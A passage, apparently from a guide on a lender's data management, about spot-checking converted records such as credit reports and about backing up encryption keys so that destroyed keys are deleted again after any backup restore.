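chance of finding at least one of them, and a test of 300 has a 95% chance. A person should also read a few, because a program may not notice that the credit report has come out as a blank page.

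The keys need backups too, since losing them would make every record unreadable, but restoring a backup can also bring back keys that the lender had destroyed. The lender can keep the encrypted content in long-term backups and the keys in separate backups that it overwrites at least every 30 days. A destroyed key is then gone from every backup within 30 days. The lender also needs a list of the destroyed keys' numbers, so that after any restore, its software can delete those keys again before staff can use the system.
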